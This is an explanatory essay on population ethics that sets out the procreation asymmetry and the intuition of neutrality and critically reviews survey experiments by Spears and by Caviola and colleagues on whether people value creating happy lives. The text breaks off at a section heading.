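# What ordinary people think about creating happy beings and helping existing ones

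## What is in dispute about creating happy people, and how can it be tested?

Population ethics is the part of moral philosophy that deals with choices affecting how many people will ever live and who they will be. A couple deciding whether to have a child makes such a choice, and so does a government that changes its child benefits, because a few extra births now mean some extra people in every later generation. Philosophers in the field disagree about whether it is good to bring a happy person into existence, or only good to benefit people who already exist.

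In 1973 the philosopher Jan Narveson gave an answer that the field still quotes: "We are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." Narveson had already argued in *Utilitarianism and New Generations* (1967) that utilitarianism, the theory that we ought to produce as much happiness as we can, is about the happiness of the people whom an act affects. People who are never born, Narveson wrote, are "not just a special kind of people", so a couple who decide against having a child deprive nobody, but if they have a child whose life is miserable, they have made somebody miserable. The child's misery would therefore be a reason not to have it, while its happiness would be no reason to have it.

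### The positions

Broome (2005), in *Should We Value Population?*, called the second half of the slogan the intuition of neutrality: the view that adding a person with a good life makes the world neither better nor worse. A good life here is one with welfare above the neutral level, at which a life is neither good nor bad for the person living it. Broome called this "our commonest intuition" and pointed out how much ordinary policy relies on it. Economists who value a road-safety scheme count the people it will save. They leave out the children and grandchildren those people will have, although these descendants are predictable and their combined welfare will usually be far greater than that of the people saved.

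Broome argues that scarce resources on a crowded planet can't explain why we are neutral about creating possible people, who will exist only if someone makes a certain choice. Existing people, who are alive whatever anyone decides, also use up resources year after year, yet we work hard to keep them alive.

The slogan covers only happy lives. McMahan (1981), in *Problems of Population Theory*, gave the standard formulation of the whole pattern of opinion, which also covers bad lives. If a person's life would be worse than no life at all, that is a strong moral reason not to create the person. If the life would be worth living, that provides "no (or only a relatively weak) moral reason" to create the person. McMahan called this the Asymmetry, and many writers now call it the procreation asymmetry. The words in parentheses allow two views. On the strict form, a good life gives no reason for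 creating it, and on the weak form it gives some reason, though a smaller one. Several later philosophers dropped the parentheses, including Frick (2014), whose *Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People* is a book-length defence of the strict form.

Many defenders of neutrality start from a person-affecting view, which holds that an outcome can be better only if it is better for someone. Parfit's *On Doing the Best for Our Children* contrasts the principle "We ought to increase happiness", under which it doesn't matter whose happiness increases, with the principle "It is better to do what affects people for the better", which requires that someone be affected.

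Totalists take the impersonal side, holding that a population is better when its total welfare is greater. The online chapter *Population Ethics* explains that, on this view, raising an existing person's welfare and adding a person with a positive life are two ways to the same end. Averagists hold that a population is better when its average welfare is greater. *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) describes a notorious consequence of each view. A totalist has to prefer a large enough population whose lives are barely worth living to a small one of perfectly happy people. Parfit named this the Repugnant Conclusion. An averagist has to accept that a world of ten people in extreme misery improves when an eleventh arrives who is slightly less miserable.

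Partly to escape the Repugnant Conclusion, some philosophers hold that adding a new life is an improvement only if its welfare exceeds a critical level $c$. On this view, the value of a population is $\sum_i (w_i - c)$, where $w_i$ is the welfare of person $i$. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) notes that totalism is the special case in which $c$ is zero.

### One example, worked through

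Suppose a world has 1,000 people, each with a welfare level of +50, where 0 is neutral. Helping would raise each person's welfare by 10. Creating would add 200 people at +50 without changing anyone else's welfare. Both options add 10,000 units of welfare (1,000 × 10 and 200 × 50).

A totalist therefore considers the options equally good. An averagist prefers helping, which raises the average to 60, whereas creating leaves it at 50. Someone who holds the intuition of neutrality also gives creating no value, but agrees with the averagist here only because the newcomers are at the existing average. If the 200 newcomers were at +70, the average would rise to about 53, and the averagist would consider creating them good. If they were at +40, it would fall to about 48, and the averagist would consider creating them bad. The believer in neutrality would still give creating no value in either case.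 With a critical level of 20, each newcomer at +50 contributes 30, so creating is worth 6,000, compared with 10,000 for helping.

If the 200 new lives are instead bad, at −50, almost everyone thinks it would be worse to add these people. Neutrality alone can't explain this, because strictly it covers only good lives. The most natural argument for neutrality is that nobody is better off for having been created, but the same reasoning suggests that nobody is worse off either, since the alternative was never to exist. *It's Good To Create Happy People*, an opinion essay against the person-affecting view, gives the example of a machine that creates babies over a furnace, which by that reasoning harms nobody. Philosophers who like the slogan therefore need a separate claim about bad lives, and neutrality together with that claim gives the strict asymmetry.

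| View | Help: 1,000 people gain 10 each | Create 200 people at +50 | Create 200 people at −50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Totalism | +10,000 | +10,000 | −10,000 |
| Averagism (change in the average) | +10 | 0 | −16.7 |
| Critical level of 20 | +10,000 | +6,000 | −14,000 |
| Neutrality, stretched to cover every life | +10,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Strict asymmetry | +10,000 | 0 | −10,000 |
| Weak asymmetry (good new lives at half weight, say) | +10,000 | +5,000 | −10,000 |

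The asymmetry is hard to justify. McMahan showed that Narveson's claim that conception neither benefits nor harms the child explains only why we have no reason to create happy children, not why we have reason to avoid creating miserable ones. McMahan considers adding a rule that an act can be faulted as worse for people only if some actual person, present or future, ends up worse off because of it. This would explain both, since a miserable child can complain of having been created and a happy child who never exists can't complain of anything. But suppose a woman has a temporary condition that would leave any child she conceives now with a handicap. If she waits, she will have a different, healthy child. If she doesn't, her child will have a life worth living and no complaint, since waiting would have meant that this child never existed. So the rule gives her no reason to wait, though most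 people think she has one.

Broome showed that "neither better nor worse" can't mean "equally good", which is a difficulty for neutrality. If adding the 200 people at +50 and adding the same 200 at +60 each left the world exactly as good as before, the two enlarged worlds would be equally good. But they contain the same 1,200 people, and the +60 world is better for 200 of them and worse for none.

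Defenders of neutrality usually answer that a world with the newcomers and a world without them can't be ranked precisely against each other. This answer has a problem too, which a case from *It's Good To Create Happy People* shows when applied to the example. Suppose the newcomers' lives are at only +20, while the original 1,000 people each go up by one point, to 51. That looks like an improvement on the starting world, because the existing people all gain and the new people have good lives. But a world with all 1,200 at +50 is better still, with a higher total (60,000 against 55,000) and more equality. If the world with the newcomers at +20 is better than the starting world, then the world with everyone at +50 is also better than the starting world, which the believer in neutrality denies. So the believer must either deny that the first change was an improvement or give up the principle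 that if A is better than B and B is better than C, A is better than C.

### Three claims that people run together

Someone who would rather help the 1,000 than create the 200 might be relying on any of these claims, or on more than one:

- New happy lives add no value.
- New suffering counts for more than new happiness.
- Existing people come first.

They are independent of each other. A person who thinks suffering counts double can still think new happy lives are good, and would value the 200 good lives at +10,000 and the 200 bad ones at −20,000. This ratio is the same as in the last row of the table, so questions about new people alone can't distinguish someone who gives extra weight to all suffering from someone who gives less weight to the happiness of new people. To tell them apart, a researcher also has to ask about happiness and suffering among people who already exist.

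As Maskin explains in *Commentary on Partha Dasgupta's Birth and Death*, the economist Partha Dasgupta gives existing people priority without being neutral about new ones. Dasgupta holds that life is good for a person at any level above zero, but that people now alive may give those not yet alive less weight than themselves. He adapts this from the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's idea that each of us may favour our own interests to some degree. If the weight given to new people is one half, the 200 happy newcomers are worth 5,000, which is less than the 10,000 from helping but well above zero. If the same weight applies to bad lives, 200 people at −50 count for −5,000, so this kind of priority reduces the weight of new misery as well as new happiness and is not a version of the asymmetry.

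Dasgupta, in *Birth and Death* (2016), accepts the odd-looking consequence that the ranking depends on the state of affairs in which one makes it. Before the 200 exist, helping existing people ranks higher. Once they exist, they count in full like anyone else, and from their standpoint the two options rank equally. Critics have called this incoherent. Dasgupta replies that it would be incoherent only for a judge with no particular standpoint, and that real people choosing whether to have children always have one.

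### Better worlds and right acts

Everything in the table is a judgment of outcomes (philosophers say "axiological"), which is about which state of the world is better. A judgment of acts ("deontic") is about what someone may, should or must do. Much of the confusion over neutrality arises when the two judgments diverge.

Broome observes that few people would think a couple acts wrongly if they stay childless because they expect their own lives to go better that way, even though their child would be happy. That judgment about the act is compatible with believing that the world would have been a little better with the child in it, since people may permissibly leave many good things undone. Broome takes common opinion to go further and hold that there is "no positive reason at all" for the couple to have the child. This stronger claim is the one in dispute. The distinction between whether an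 act is wrong and which outcome is better also matters at the largest scale. Pummer, in *Future Suffering and the Non Identity Problem*, objects to total utilitarianism, a theory of what we must do, because it could require us to let existing people bear enormous burdens so that the far future contains very many happy people. A reader may fully share this objection and still think the populous future is better.

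Broome himself ended by rejecting neutrality about outcomes, reluctantly, since he finds it attractive, and allowed that a version about acts might be defensible.

Some evidence suggests that ordinary people's answers depend on the kind of question they are asked. In preliminary studies by Caviola and colleagues, participants required a larger share of a population to be happy before they would press a button to create it than when they judged only whether it was good overall. The researchers caution that differences in framing could explain part of the gap.

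### Why ask the public?

Surveys bear on this dispute more than on most in philosophy, because philosophers have openly appealed to what people in general think. McMahan wrote that the Asymmetry is "approved both by Narveson and by common sense". Frick wrote that it strikes many people as highly plausible, including some who have opposed it in print. Neither offered data. Much of the case for the Asymmetry rests on its appeal, because it has proved so hard to derive from anything more basic. In 2009 McMahan, who in the end rejects it, still described it as intuitively compelling and extraordinarily difficult to justify. The philosopher Melinda Roberts has said that there would be no sense in defending it if we did not find it highly intuitive.

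The economist Dean Spears treated these remarks as a testable claim. In *The Asymmetry of Population Ethics* (2019), he noted that nobody had measured how widespread the belief is. If most people don't hold it, its defenders can no longer argue from the premise that most people do, though how much this weakens their case depends on whether such intuitions are evidence at all.

In what economists call the questionnaire-experimental method, the researcher describes a specific situation in a few sentences and asks for a moral opinion, instead of asking people whether they accept an abstract principle. Participants get a small flat fee (35 or 40 cents in several of the studies by Caviola and colleagues) that doesn't depend on their answers, since the aim is to learn what they judge right, not how they would bargain. They come from online panels, mainly Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific, and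 in these two papers nearly all are American. In many of the experiments, a computer randomly assigns each person to one version of the scenario, such as one with a happy newcomer or one with an unhappy newcomer. Apart from the version they read, the groups differ only by chance, so a clear difference between their average answers must come from the wording.

Caviola and colleagues often defined happiness for participants with a scale from −100, the worst suffering imaginable, through 0, a state that feels neither good nor bad, to +100, the best bliss imaginable. Participants then compared worlds on a seven-point scale, for instance from "much worse" through "equally good" to "much better". The researchers excluded those who failed comprehension checks or rejected the scenario's assumptions. Spears described a couple with two children who are considering a third, and asked participants whether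 particular facts about the child's future would count morally for or against having it. This question is about reasons for an act, so a person can answer that the child's happiness counts in favour and still think the couple are free not to have the child.

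## Do people see a child's future happiness as a reason to have the child?

In autumn 2014, Spears presented participants on Mechanical Turk with the case of the undecided couple. The couple has a happy family, the mother isn't pregnant, and they see reasons for and against conceiving a third child. Participants read seven possible facts in random order and said whether each counted morally in favour of having the child, counted against it, or was ethically irrelevant. One fact was that the child would have an especially happy life, "well worth living and full of very much joy and well-being", and another was that the child would have an especially unhappy life, full of pain and not worth living. The other five were included only to get participants used to an odd task. For example, the couple might be about to inherit a fortune, or the child might be very good at sports.

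The instructions asked participants to imagine that the couple knew each fact, even if real parents couldn't. About 10% of those who finished gave an answer that makes little sense, such as treating the child's happiness as a reason not to have the child. Spears assumed these people were inattentive and excluded them.

This was Study 1a. In Study 1b, a separate group answered questions only about the happy life and the miserable life, on a nine-point scale with "irrelevant" in the middle and very strong reasons for and against at the ends. Anyone who chose a point other than the middle was classed as thinking that the child's future happiness or misery is relevant.

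| What counts morally | Study 1a (232 people) | Study 1b (186 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Both the child's happiness and its misery | 74.1% | 74.7% |
| Only its misery (strict asymmetry) | 12.5% | 15.1% |
| Neither | 8.6% | 7.0% |
| Only its happiness | 4.7% | 3.2% |

About three quarters of participants gave the answers that believers in the strict asymmetry say common sense rejects. A few participants counted only happiness. Hardly anyone can believe that a child's joy matters morally but its suffering doesn't, so the number of these responses roughly indicates how many careless answers got past the screening.

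Spears adds that the asymmetric answers were too rare to distinguish statistically from the view that neither fact matters. This claim is fair for Study 1a, where 29 people gave the asymmetric answers and 20 said that neither fact matters, but doubtful for Study 1b, where the numbers were 28 and 13. If the two views were equally common, chance would produce a gap that large only about three times in a hundred. The strict asymmetry was a minority view in this sample, but some people probably held it.

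### Does happiness count for less than misery?

Study 1a can't detect the weak asymmetry, because someone who thinks happiness is a small reason and misery an enormous one ticks the same boxes as someone who thinks the two reasons are equally strong. Study 1b used a nine-point scale, which can capture the difference. Spears scored the answers from −4 to +4 and calculated how much further from zero each person rated misery than happiness. For example, a person who rated misery at −4 and happiness at +2 gets a score of 2.

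The average score was above zero, so respondents gave misery more weight on average. But this average includes the 15% who gave happiness no weight. If those people all rated misery at −4, they would raise the average by 0.6 even if everyone else weighed the two equally. Spears therefore concludes only that some respondents might accept a weak asymmetry.

Study 2, from early 2015, used a finer measure of how good the child's life would be. Participants first saw a ladder with rungs from 0, the worst possible life, to 10, the best. To get used to it, they placed themselves on it, then the average American, a very poor person in a developing country, and a financially secure American with a fulfilling career and a healthy family. They then read about the couple and learned that a third child would certainly have a life at one rung, picked at random for each participant. Each participant was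 told about only one rung, so they couldn't compare a good life with a bad one and adjust their answers to match.

In the full sample of 426 people, the share who counted the child's quality of life as a reason to have the child rose by 5.4 percentage points with each extra rung, and the share who counted it as a reason against fell by 8.6 points. Only 239 participants had read carefully enough to report correctly at the end which rung they had seen and that the woman was not pregnant. Among them, the effects were slightly larger, at 6.0 and 9.5 points, as one would expect if careless answers had partly hidden a real pattern.

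Support also rose with happiness among lives that were already good. Participants in Study 1 might have taken "good" to mean little more than "not bad". In Study 2, people who saw a life at rungs 8 to 10 were more likely to count it as a reason for having the child than people who saw one at rung 6 or 7. Under the strict asymmetry, a wonderful life gives the couple no more reason to have the child than a good one does.

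The steeper slope for reasons against fits the weak asymmetry, and the difference between the slopes is statistically significant (t = 3.2, above the conventional threshold of about 2). But Spears warns against drawing strong conclusions from it. Nobody told participants that the rungs were equal steps, and the ladder doesn't mark the neutral level. If people think that moving from rung 1 to rung 2 improves a life more than moving from 8 to 9, their answers will change faster at the bottom even if they give happiness and suffering the same weight.

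### Do people change their minds when they think harder?

Spears also wanted to know whether the asymmetry is a first impression that people drop when they think about it. He took the idea from the psychologist Joshua Greene, who distinguishes fast, automatic moral reactions from slow, deliberate ones.

To measure deliberation, he used the Cognitive Reflection Test, three short arithmetic problems that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but the tempting answer is 10 cents, which would make the bat $1.10 and the total $1.20. The score roughly measures how readily someone checks their first thought.

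Spears also tested whether the order of the questions affected the answers. He expected that people asked about the happy child first would tend to say, without much thought, that its happiness is irrelevant. People who had just counted a child's misery against having it would be more likely to notice the parallel. In Study 1a, 80% of those asked about misery first said that both happiness and misery count, compared with 68% of those asked about happiness first. The share with asymmetric answers was 10% in the first group and 15% in the second, a difference that could be due to chance. In Study 1b, question order had a clearer effect on the difference between the two ratings (t = 2.70).

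Spears estimates that in Study 1a, asking about happiness first lowered the share who counted both facts by about 27 percentage points among people who answered no test questions correctly, and by almost nothing among people who answered three correctly. This difference falls slightly short of the usual standard of statistical significance.

Spears (2022) later described the finding more strongly in *Reply to Aaron*, writing that people who got the tricky questions right were more likely to reject the asymmetry. The appendix to the original paper doesn't support this for Study 1a. Among participants asked about misery first, each correct answer on the test was associated with a chance of counting both facts that was about seven percentage points lower. Among those asked about happiness first, it was about two points higher. In that study, the test score mostly predicts how easily the order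 of questions sways people, not which view they hold.

Study 2 is better evidence because a computer randomly assigned people to take the test just before or just after the question about the child. Earlier research had suggested that taking the test makes people think more carefully. Among those who took it first, the share who counted the child's life as a reason to have the child rose more steeply with each rung, while answers about reasons against were unaffected. Spears predicted this pattern, but a difference that large would occur by chance about eight times in a hundred.

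A simpler explanation for the order effect is that people like to be consistent. Someone who has just said that a child's misery counts against having it may feel obliged to say that happiness counts in favour, even if they haven't thought any harder. So it is plausible but far from established that reflection weakens the asymmetry, and Spears's further argument that reflective answers deserve more trust depends on that claim.

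In Study 1a, men were also more likely than women to say that both facts count (about 84% compared with 67%) and less likely to give the asymmetric answers (7% compared with 17%). Most of the difference came from the happy child, whose happiness counted for 87% of men and 72% of women. Spears had not set out to study this difference and only guesses at the reasons. One guess is that women bear most of the burden of having children, which men may underestimate. Another is that some participants had the politics of abortion in mind, although the question was only about what should matter to the couple. In a 2017 study by Spears, women were also less inclined than men to choose larger but less well-off populations. Even among women in Study 1a, almost four times as many counted both facts as gave the asymmetric answers.

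### Did participants mean what Spears took them to mean?

The strict asymmetry concerns what a good life counts for *in itself*, all else being equal. Aaron (2022), in *Reply to Spears’s ‘The Asymmetry of Population Ethics’*, argued that participants could have accepted this claim and still ticked "in favour" for some other reason. If so, the 74% is weak evidence about whether people accept the asymmetry.

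The most obvious other reason is that a happy child brings joy to its parents and siblings, and the question in Study 1 did not exclude this.

Spears had seen the problem and tested for it in January 2018 with 264 new participants. They answered the same ladder question, without the reflection test. Half also read that the good and bad consequences balance, so that the parents, their other children and everybody else except the baby "will be just as well off" either way. The extra text made no detectable difference. Each rung raised the share in favour by 5.8 percentage points with the text and 5.4 without it.

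Spears takes this as good evidence that benefits to the family don't drive the results. If the balancing text had removed the effect of the child's quality of life altogether, the experiment would almost certainly have shown it, but with so few participants it could have missed a reduction by half. So benefits to the family can't be the whole explanation for people's answers, but they could be a sizeable part.

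Aaron has a different complaint, that the text tells participants nobody else will be affected but doesn't say that the *couple* know this. A doctor who is convinced that a medicine will work arguably has a reason to give it, even if it will do nothing. In the same way, participants might think that the couple have a reason to go ahead because they expect the child to bring the family joy. This seems far-fetched, because a participant would have to accept that the family will be no happier and then credit the couple with a reason based on their mistake. Adding a sentence to the survey saying that the couple know nobody else will be affected would settle the question.

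### Good news that removes a worry

The couple in the story are undecided, and Aaron suggests that participants will naturally imagine why. Perhaps the couple are afraid that the child will be seriously ill, or so unhappy that caring for it will exhaust everyone. News that the child will be very happy removes these fears, so it is clearly relevant to their decision. With only three answers to choose from, a participant who has this in mind will probably tick "in favour", even if they think the news only removes a reason against having the child and doesn't supply a reason to have it.

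Study 2 partly answers this objection. A child certain to have a life at rung 7 won't be miserable, so if happiness counted only because it ruled out misery, support should level off at about rung 7. Instead, it kept rising. However, a life at rung 7 might still include a painful illness that a life at rung 10 would not.

### Happiness that only cancels reasons against

Aaron's next objection is harder to answer. Some philosophers think a consideration can weaken the reasons against an act without being a reason for it. Aaron calls this a "mere dampener" and compares it to a shock absorber, which softens the jolt from a bump in the road without removing the bump.

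He takes the idea from defenders of the strict asymmetry, such as Frick, who need it to answer an objection. Every life contains some pain. If that pain is a reason against creating a person and the joy is no reason in favour, it seems that nobody should have children, at least as far as the children's own welfare is concerned. The defenders reply that the joy can cancel the reasons against creating a person but can't add a reason in favour.

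Suppose a couple is considering a third child, and the reasons against, some pain in the child's own life and less attention for its siblings, have a total weight of 6. If the child's joy is a reason in favour with a weight of 10, the balance is +4 and the couple have a reason to go ahead. If the joy is a dampener, which only weakens the reasons against, it reduces the 6 to zero and the couple have no reason either way. Participants with either view would want to say that the joy helps the case for having the child, and would have no way to indicate which view they held.

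None of the experiments can distinguish between these two views. On both, support should rise with the child's quality of life, since more joy cancels more of the reasons against having the child. The balancing text doesn't help, because it doesn't change the pains in the child's own life and covers only how well off other people are. As Aaron points out, parents might still feel that they owe their existing children their personal attention, even if the children would do equally well in childcare.

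Spears replied that "intuition is supposed to come before theory". If isolating the asymmetry takes this much philosophical sophistication, he argued, then it is just another scholarly proposition, and its defenders can't appeal to it as something people feel before they theorise.

This is a good reply to anyone who uses the asymmetry as a premise on the grounds that everybody finds it obvious, but it is a weaker defence of the 74%. Aaron's argument only requires participants' reactions to work the way he describes. They don't need to know what a dampener is, just as people can follow a rule of grammar they couldn't state. If no option in the survey fit their reaction, they would have chosen the closest one. Aaron doubts that adding more options would be enough, because people may feel that there is "more overall reason" to have the child without knowing why. He would rather change the story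 so that the couple have no worries that the child's happiness could cancel.

### Religious motives

Aaron's last objection is that some participants may think that God wants people to have children. Spears reports nothing about participants' religion, so we can't check this directly. But a religious duty to have children would presumably apply equally to a child at rung 6 and a child at rung 9, so it can't easily explain why support rises with the child's quality of life. It could raise overall support if it affected answers about happy children but not those about unhappy ones.

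### The 47% figure

Aaron also noticed that the results of Spears's studies don't match very well. In Study 1, 78% or 79% of participants counted the child's happiness as a reason to have the child. In Study 2, by Aaron's reading of the graphs, about 47% did, even among participants who learned that the child would have the best possible life. The figure was about 56% for those who had just taken the reflection test and about 38% for the others. In the 2018 experiment, the overall figure was again about 47%.

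Part of the drop may be due to wording. In Study 1a, the third answer was only that the fact is ethically irrelevant to whether to have the child. In Study 2, Spears added that it "might matter to the couple for reasons unrelated to morality", which gave people who regard family size as a private matter an obvious answer to choose. In Study 1a, those people may have picked "in favour" because no other answer suited them better, or they may have picked "irrelevant", in which case some of the 12.5% did not believe in the asymmetry.

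But wording can't easily explain the whole drop, because it applied equally to bad lives, where the drop was smaller. By Spears's fitted line, about 75% counted the worst possible life against having the child, compared with 87% and 90% for the miserable life in Study 1. Because people were randomly assigned, those who saw the worst life are comparable with those who saw the best. So if 75% count the worst life as a reason against having the child and only 47% count the best life as a reason for it, at least 28% must do the first but not the second. That is about twice the share who gave the asymmetric answers in Study 1, and it could be as high as 53%.

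Only about 40 people saw each rung, so the percentages could easily be off by ten points or more. And some of the 28% may think happiness is a reason, but one too weak to mention. Still, the share of people who could hold asymmetric views is far higher in Study 2 than in Study 1. Both studies contradict the idea that almost everyone holds them.

Spears writes that the true share of people who find the asymmetry plausible is "almost certainly not a number in my paper", and that his point would hold whether the share was a quarter, a half or three quarters. He argues that support that varies so much between people and between wordings is too weak to overturn the basic principles of welfare economics, such as the principle that a change is an improvement if it makes some people better off and nobody worse off. He says that intuition supports those principles robustly, but he admits in a footnote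 that his evidence is his informal experience with population experts and a conjecture that careful experiments would agree. Philosophers had offered much the same kind of evidence for the asymmetry.

### Later evidence

Spears wrote that experiments on Aaron's hypotheses would be feasible and that he would be excited to read them, but nobody seems to have published one. The existing evidence is informal, and some of it supports Aaron's hypotheses.

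Two small surveys came up in the comments on Magnus Vinding's essay *Critique of MacAskill’s “Is It Good to Make Happy People?”*. One commenter quoted a statement of the strict asymmetry that explicitly sets aside a new life's effects on others, and guessed that at most 5% of Americans would agree with it. After polling 58 people, the commenter conceded that the view was much more common than that. The statement's wording excludes benefits to the family, as Aaron wanted, but respondents had to accept or reject a philosopher's sentence, and people are often inclined to agree with survey statements.

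The other survey was a pilot by Caviola and colleagues with 101 participants. David Althaus, one of the researchers, described it in the same discussion. Participants imagined a magical machine that creates a person at the push of a button. On a scale from 1 (extremely bad) to 7 (extremely good), those who read about a happy person rated creating them at 4.4, barely above the neutral midpoint of 4. Those who read about an unhappy person gave a rating of 1.4. Happiness counted for very little in this story, which had no family to enjoy the happy child and no undecided couple with worries to relieve, as Aaron would predict.

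Althaus himself attributed this result to the machine and the button. When the researchers asked about *preventing* a person's creation instead, the ratings were 3.1 for a happy person and 5.5 for an unhappy one, so most of the asymmetry disappeared. In their published experiments, which also involved no parents or siblings, Caviola and colleagues found that participants did think it good to create a happy person. However, in *Unjournal eval of Caviola et al 2022*, The Unjournal's public review of the paper, Bruers expressed only "weak confidence" in the conclusion that people lack the asymmetry intuition.

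## Do people think one more happy person makes the world better?

In two published experiments, Caviola and colleagues had participants compare a world with the same world plus one extra person. The comparison involved no parents and no couple undecided about having a child. Participants rated how much better or worse the extra person made the world "in terms of its overall value", on a scale from 1 (much worse) through 4 (equally good) to 7 (much better). The researchers didn't ask whether anyone should create this person.

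This tests the intuition of neutrality almost directly. Someone who holds it should answer 4 when the newcomer has a good life, as should someone who holds the strict asymmetry, who should also answer less than 4 when the newcomer is miserable.

### The scale and the three worlds

Participants first learned the happiness scale, which runs from −100 (the worst suffering imaginable) to +100 (the best bliss imaginable). A person at +1 feels only slightly better than neutral. Participants then answered two questions to check that they accepted these definitions of the endpoints.

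The ends of the scale are extreme. In the discussion under *Critique of MacAskill’s “Is It Good to Make Happy People?”*, Althaus joked that someone who spent their whole life high on ecstasy and feeling as if they had just found their soulmate would still fall short of +100. He put brutal torture at about −90.

In Study 2a, 157 Americans on Mechanical Turk imagined a world of one million people, all at 0. They first rated adding one more person at 0, whose life would be exactly neutral overall. Then they rated adding a person at +100 and adding one at −100, on separate pages and in random order.

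Each participant in Study 2a rated both the happy and the unhappy newcomer, so some may have made their second answer consistent with their first. In Study 2b, the researchers avoided this by showing each of 369 Americans on Prolific only one of the two. They also varied the starting world, which was either empty or held ten billion people at happiness level 0. Everyone rated a neutral newcomer afterwards.

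| World before the addition | Happy newcomer (+100) | Unhappy newcomer (−100) | Neutral newcomer (0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One million neutral people (Study 2a) | 5.06 | 3.08 | 4.23 |
| Nobody (Study 2b) | 5.64 | 2.38 | 4.25 |
| Ten billion neutral people (Study 2b) | 4.74 | 3.14 | 4.04 |

In all three worlds, people rated the happy newcomer well above 4 on average, a difference far too large to be explained by chance. Caviola and colleagues therefore conclude that people don't regard creating a happy person as neutral.

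Some philosophers would object that "equally good" is the wrong label for neutrality, because they think the two worlds can't be ranked precisely against each other. In Study 2b, people with this view could instead answer that the question made no sense or that they didn't know. Only seven people gave that answer for any of the newcomers, and the researchers left them out of the analysis.

### Do happiness and suffering count equally?

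The second conclusion surprised the researchers, who had predicted that adding a miserable person would make the world worse by more than adding a blissful person would make it better. They based this prediction on earlier experiments in the same paper, in which participants wanted more happy than unhappy people before they considered a population worth having.

To compare the effects of adding a happy and an unhappy person, the researchers measured how far each rating lay from 4. In Study 2a, the happy newcomer raised the rating by 1.06 points and the unhappy newcomer lowered it by 0.92. In Study 2b, the happy and unhappy newcomers moved the rating by 1.64 and 1.62 points in the empty world, and by 0.74 and 0.86 in the full one. The difference between the two effects was not statistically significant in any of these comparisons, and the researchers describe the judgments as symmetrical.

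They suggest that judging the addition of one person is different in kind from judging a whole population. The other lives were also neutral, so the new person's happiness or misery stood out, which may have made the judgment easy.

The researchers preregistered neither study, although they preregistered several others in the paper. Preregistering a study means putting the predictions and planned analysis on record before collecting data, which prevents researchers from choosing whichever analysis gives the result they hoped for. That risk seems small here, because the result went against what they say they expected. A bigger problem is that they roughly estimated the sample sizes instead of calculating how many people they would need to detect an asymmetry of a given size.

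A difference that isn't statistically significant may still be real, but the published statistics let us estimate roughly how large it could be. In Study 2a, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from suffering moving the rating 0.08 points more than happiness to happiness moving it 0.36 points more. If participants had given happiness half the weight of suffering, suffering would have moved the rating nearly half a point more than happiness. Study 2a rules that out, at least for the average participant.

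The results for the full world in Study 2b are much less able to rule out an asymmetry. Suffering could have moved the rating by as much as 0.4 points more than happiness did, which is a lot when happiness moved it by only 0.74, so the study could easily have missed a moderate asymmetry.

### The neutral newcomer

Participants also thought that adding a person whose life was exactly neutral slightly improved the world. The average rating was 4.23 in Study 2a and 4.25 in the empty world. Perhaps they valued life itself, or thought that even a neutral life would contain good things besides happiness, such as knowledge or friendship.

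If people generally like there to be more people, that could hide an asymmetry. They would rate adding a happy person as better, and adding an unhappy person as less bad, than they otherwise would. The two ratings could then be equally far from 4 even if people give suffering more weight than happiness.

Caviola and colleagues checked for this by repeating their analysis with each participant's rating of the neutral newcomer as a statistical control. The result barely changed, and they concluded that the symmetry remained. But this control couldn't have revealed the problem, because it adjusts for differences between participants in how much they like extra people while still measuring both ratings from 4. Removing the liking itself requires measuring both ratings from the rating of the neutral newcomer instead.

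| World before the addition | Happy newcomer, compared with neutral | Unhappy newcomer, compared with neutral |
|---|---|---|
| One million neutral people | +0.83 | −1.15 |
| Nobody | +1.39 | −1.87 |
| Ten billion neutral people | +0.70 | −0.90 |

By this measure, suffering moved the ratings about 1.3 to 1.4 times as much as happiness in every world. The paper doesn't test these differences. A rough calculation from the published averages and spreads suggests that the difference is borderline significant in Study 2a, significant in the empty world and not significant in the full one.

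The right starting point depends on the claim being tested. The procreation asymmetry is about whether to add a life, so 4 is the natural starting point, and the average participant's judgments look roughly symmetrical when measured from there. The claim that new suffering counts for more than new happiness is about what happiness and suffering contribute to a life, apart from any value people place on there being a life at all. The neutral newcomer is the better starting point for that claim, and these studies give the claim modest support.

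The ratings of the neutral newcomer are also evidence against a critical level above zero. If a new life had to exceed +20 to improve the world, adding someone at 0 would make the world worse. On average, participants didn't think that adding this person made any of the three worlds worse.

### Could people be thinking about averages?

Someone who judges a world by its average happiness would also favor adding the happy person, because a person at +100 raises the average when everyone else is at 0. So the rating above 4 might not reflect any value people place on an extra happy life in itself.

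The size of the increase differs enormously between the worlds:

- With one million neutral people, the newcomer raises the average from 0 to about 0.0001.
- With ten billion, the average rises to 0.00000001, a hundred-millionth of a point.
- An empty world has no average, but with one blissful inhabitant its average is +100.

If participants had rated the worlds in proportion to these changes, the rating in the full world would have been indistinguishable from 4, but it was 4.74. Most people would surely regard a hundred-millionth of a point as nothing, so concern for the average probably isn't the whole explanation.

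However, the test isn't decisive. A strict averagist must count even a minute increase in average happiness as an improvement, and the smallest improvement participants could report was one point on a seven-point scale. An averagist who had worked out the arithmetic might therefore have answered 5.

The results also fit poorly with totalism. The happy newcomer adds 100 units of welfare to the total in every world, so a totalist should give the same answer whether the world is empty or full. Participants thought the happy newcomer improved the empty world by more than twice as much as the full one, and that the unhappy newcomer made the empty world worse by nearly twice as much. This effect of the starting world was large and very unlikely to be due to chance.

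The main pattern can't be explained by participants worrying that the full world was overcrowded or disliking a world with nobody in it. Either feeling should make any newcomer more welcome in the empty world than in the full one, but the unhappy newcomer got a lower rating in the empty world. Some participants may still have had such feelings, which would explain why even a neutral newcomer improved the empty world slightly.

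A concern for averages fits this pattern, as Caviola and colleagues suggest. So does the view that each extra happy or miserable life matters less when there are already many people. People may also be thinking in proportions, a habit psychologists have found in other settings. Caviola and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants preferred saving 225 people out of 300 to saving 230 out of 900. Thinking this way could lead people to give more weight to a person added to an empty world, who makes up its entire population, than to one added to a world of ten billion.

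These experiments can't distinguish between the explanations, because the average and the total always move in the same direction. If the people already there had been at +50 and the newcomer at +20, the total would have risen and the average would have fallen, so participants would have had to favour one or the other.

### What participants didn't have to consider

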